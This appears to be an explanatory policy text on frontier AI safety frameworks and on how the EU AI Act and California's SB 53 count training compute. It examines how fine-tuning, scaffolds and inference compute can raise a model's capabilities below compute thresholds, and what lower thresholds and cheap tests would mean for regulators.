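The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound. OpenAI also considers tools when it judges a model. Its *Path to Astra* explains that Astra meets the framework's "Critical" cyber level because, with the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had only preliminary evidence that Astra might reach that level, but it changed its assessment after further tests. The framework is also changing, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

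Google DeepMind has added "tracked capability levels" to its framework to give an earlier signal than its critical levels, according to Future AGI, which sells tools for testing AI. These levels could serve the same purpose as a buffer if DeepMind sets each one far enough below the critical level.

The companies disagree about whether to track persuasion:

- Google DeepMind has a critical level for harmful manipulation.
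- OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework, from 2023, but dropped it in April 2025.
- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no threshold for it. Its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to meet legal requirements, does cover harmful manipulation, as Anthropic (2026) explains.

European rules reduce these differences. Companies can follow the EU's Code of Practice to meet the Artificial Intelligence Act's requirements for the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) notes that companies signing the code must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

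Signatories must also use state-of-the-art elicitation that matches the abilities of likely misusers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). This could include fine-tuning, scaffolds and extra inference compute. But the state of the art is less advanced for manipulation than for hacking, so a company that meets the standard for both could still underestimate a model's ability to manipulate more than its ability to hack.

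### How laws count post-training compute

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The total includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, sets its threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26 operations and also counts the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic, one of the law's key requirements is to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

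Both laws therefore count more compute than the pretraining compute used to calculate a CEG. The difference matters when reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute. If a developer uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and the same amount for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP exceeds California's threshold, although neither part does alone.

Different rules apply when a company modifies another company's model. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the modifying company generally takes on a provider's duties for the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The extra training behind Cursor's Composer 2.5 was far above that level, using more than five times as much compute as training its base model. Fine-tuning in the 2023 survey typically took less than 1% of the original training compute.

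An enhancement that takes little compute can therefore avoid triggering either kind of rule. Suppose a model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and fine-tuning it for hacking adds 1%. The total rises to 8.08 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the EU threshold. If the fine-tuning has a gain of 20 in hacking, the model now hacks as well as an unenhanced model trained with 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, while its other capabilities may hardly change. Enhancing a model with prompts or scaffolds adds nothing to the total.

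A separate limit on post-training may not catch such a case either. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, has proposed banning post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP, but the fine-tuning in this example takes only 8 × 10^22. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, regardless of how much compute it uses. That would cover more of the training behind recent gains, but not enhancements that other people make later.

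### Compute as a first filter

A compute threshold is still useful because developers can estimate a model's compute before training it, and applying the threshold requires no dangerous tests. Because compute tracks general ability, a threshold also covers capabilities that nobody has thought to test, and the models above it are usually the ones that could do most with a new enhancement.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) examines whether extra inference compute makes such thresholds obsolete. On GPQA Diamond, the best models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach 70%, while those trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. Making up for a tenfold difference in training compute therefore took about 14 times as many tokens. Scores also stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens, which limits how far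 a smaller model can catch up.

The limit depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two versions of gpt-oss, the larger of which took nine times as much training compute as the smaller. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from the same relative increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests customer service agents, the smaller model gained more. These benchmarks mostly have checkable answers, and the analysis leaves out repeated attempts and fine-tuning, so it offers little guidance on persuasion or on a model fine-tuned for hacking.

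Lawmakers can account for such enhancements by setting a lower threshold. If a capability becomes dangerous at 10^26 FLOP without enhancement and the largest plausible gain is 20-fold, the threshold has to be 5 × 10^24 FLOP to catch every model that could reach that level. But a threshold this low would also catch many harmless models, so regulators would need inexpensive tests to rule most of them out. The AI Act already lets the European Commission designate a model below its threshold as posing a systemic risk if the model's capabilities warrant it, and lets the developer of a model above the threshold argue that the model does not pose such a risk.
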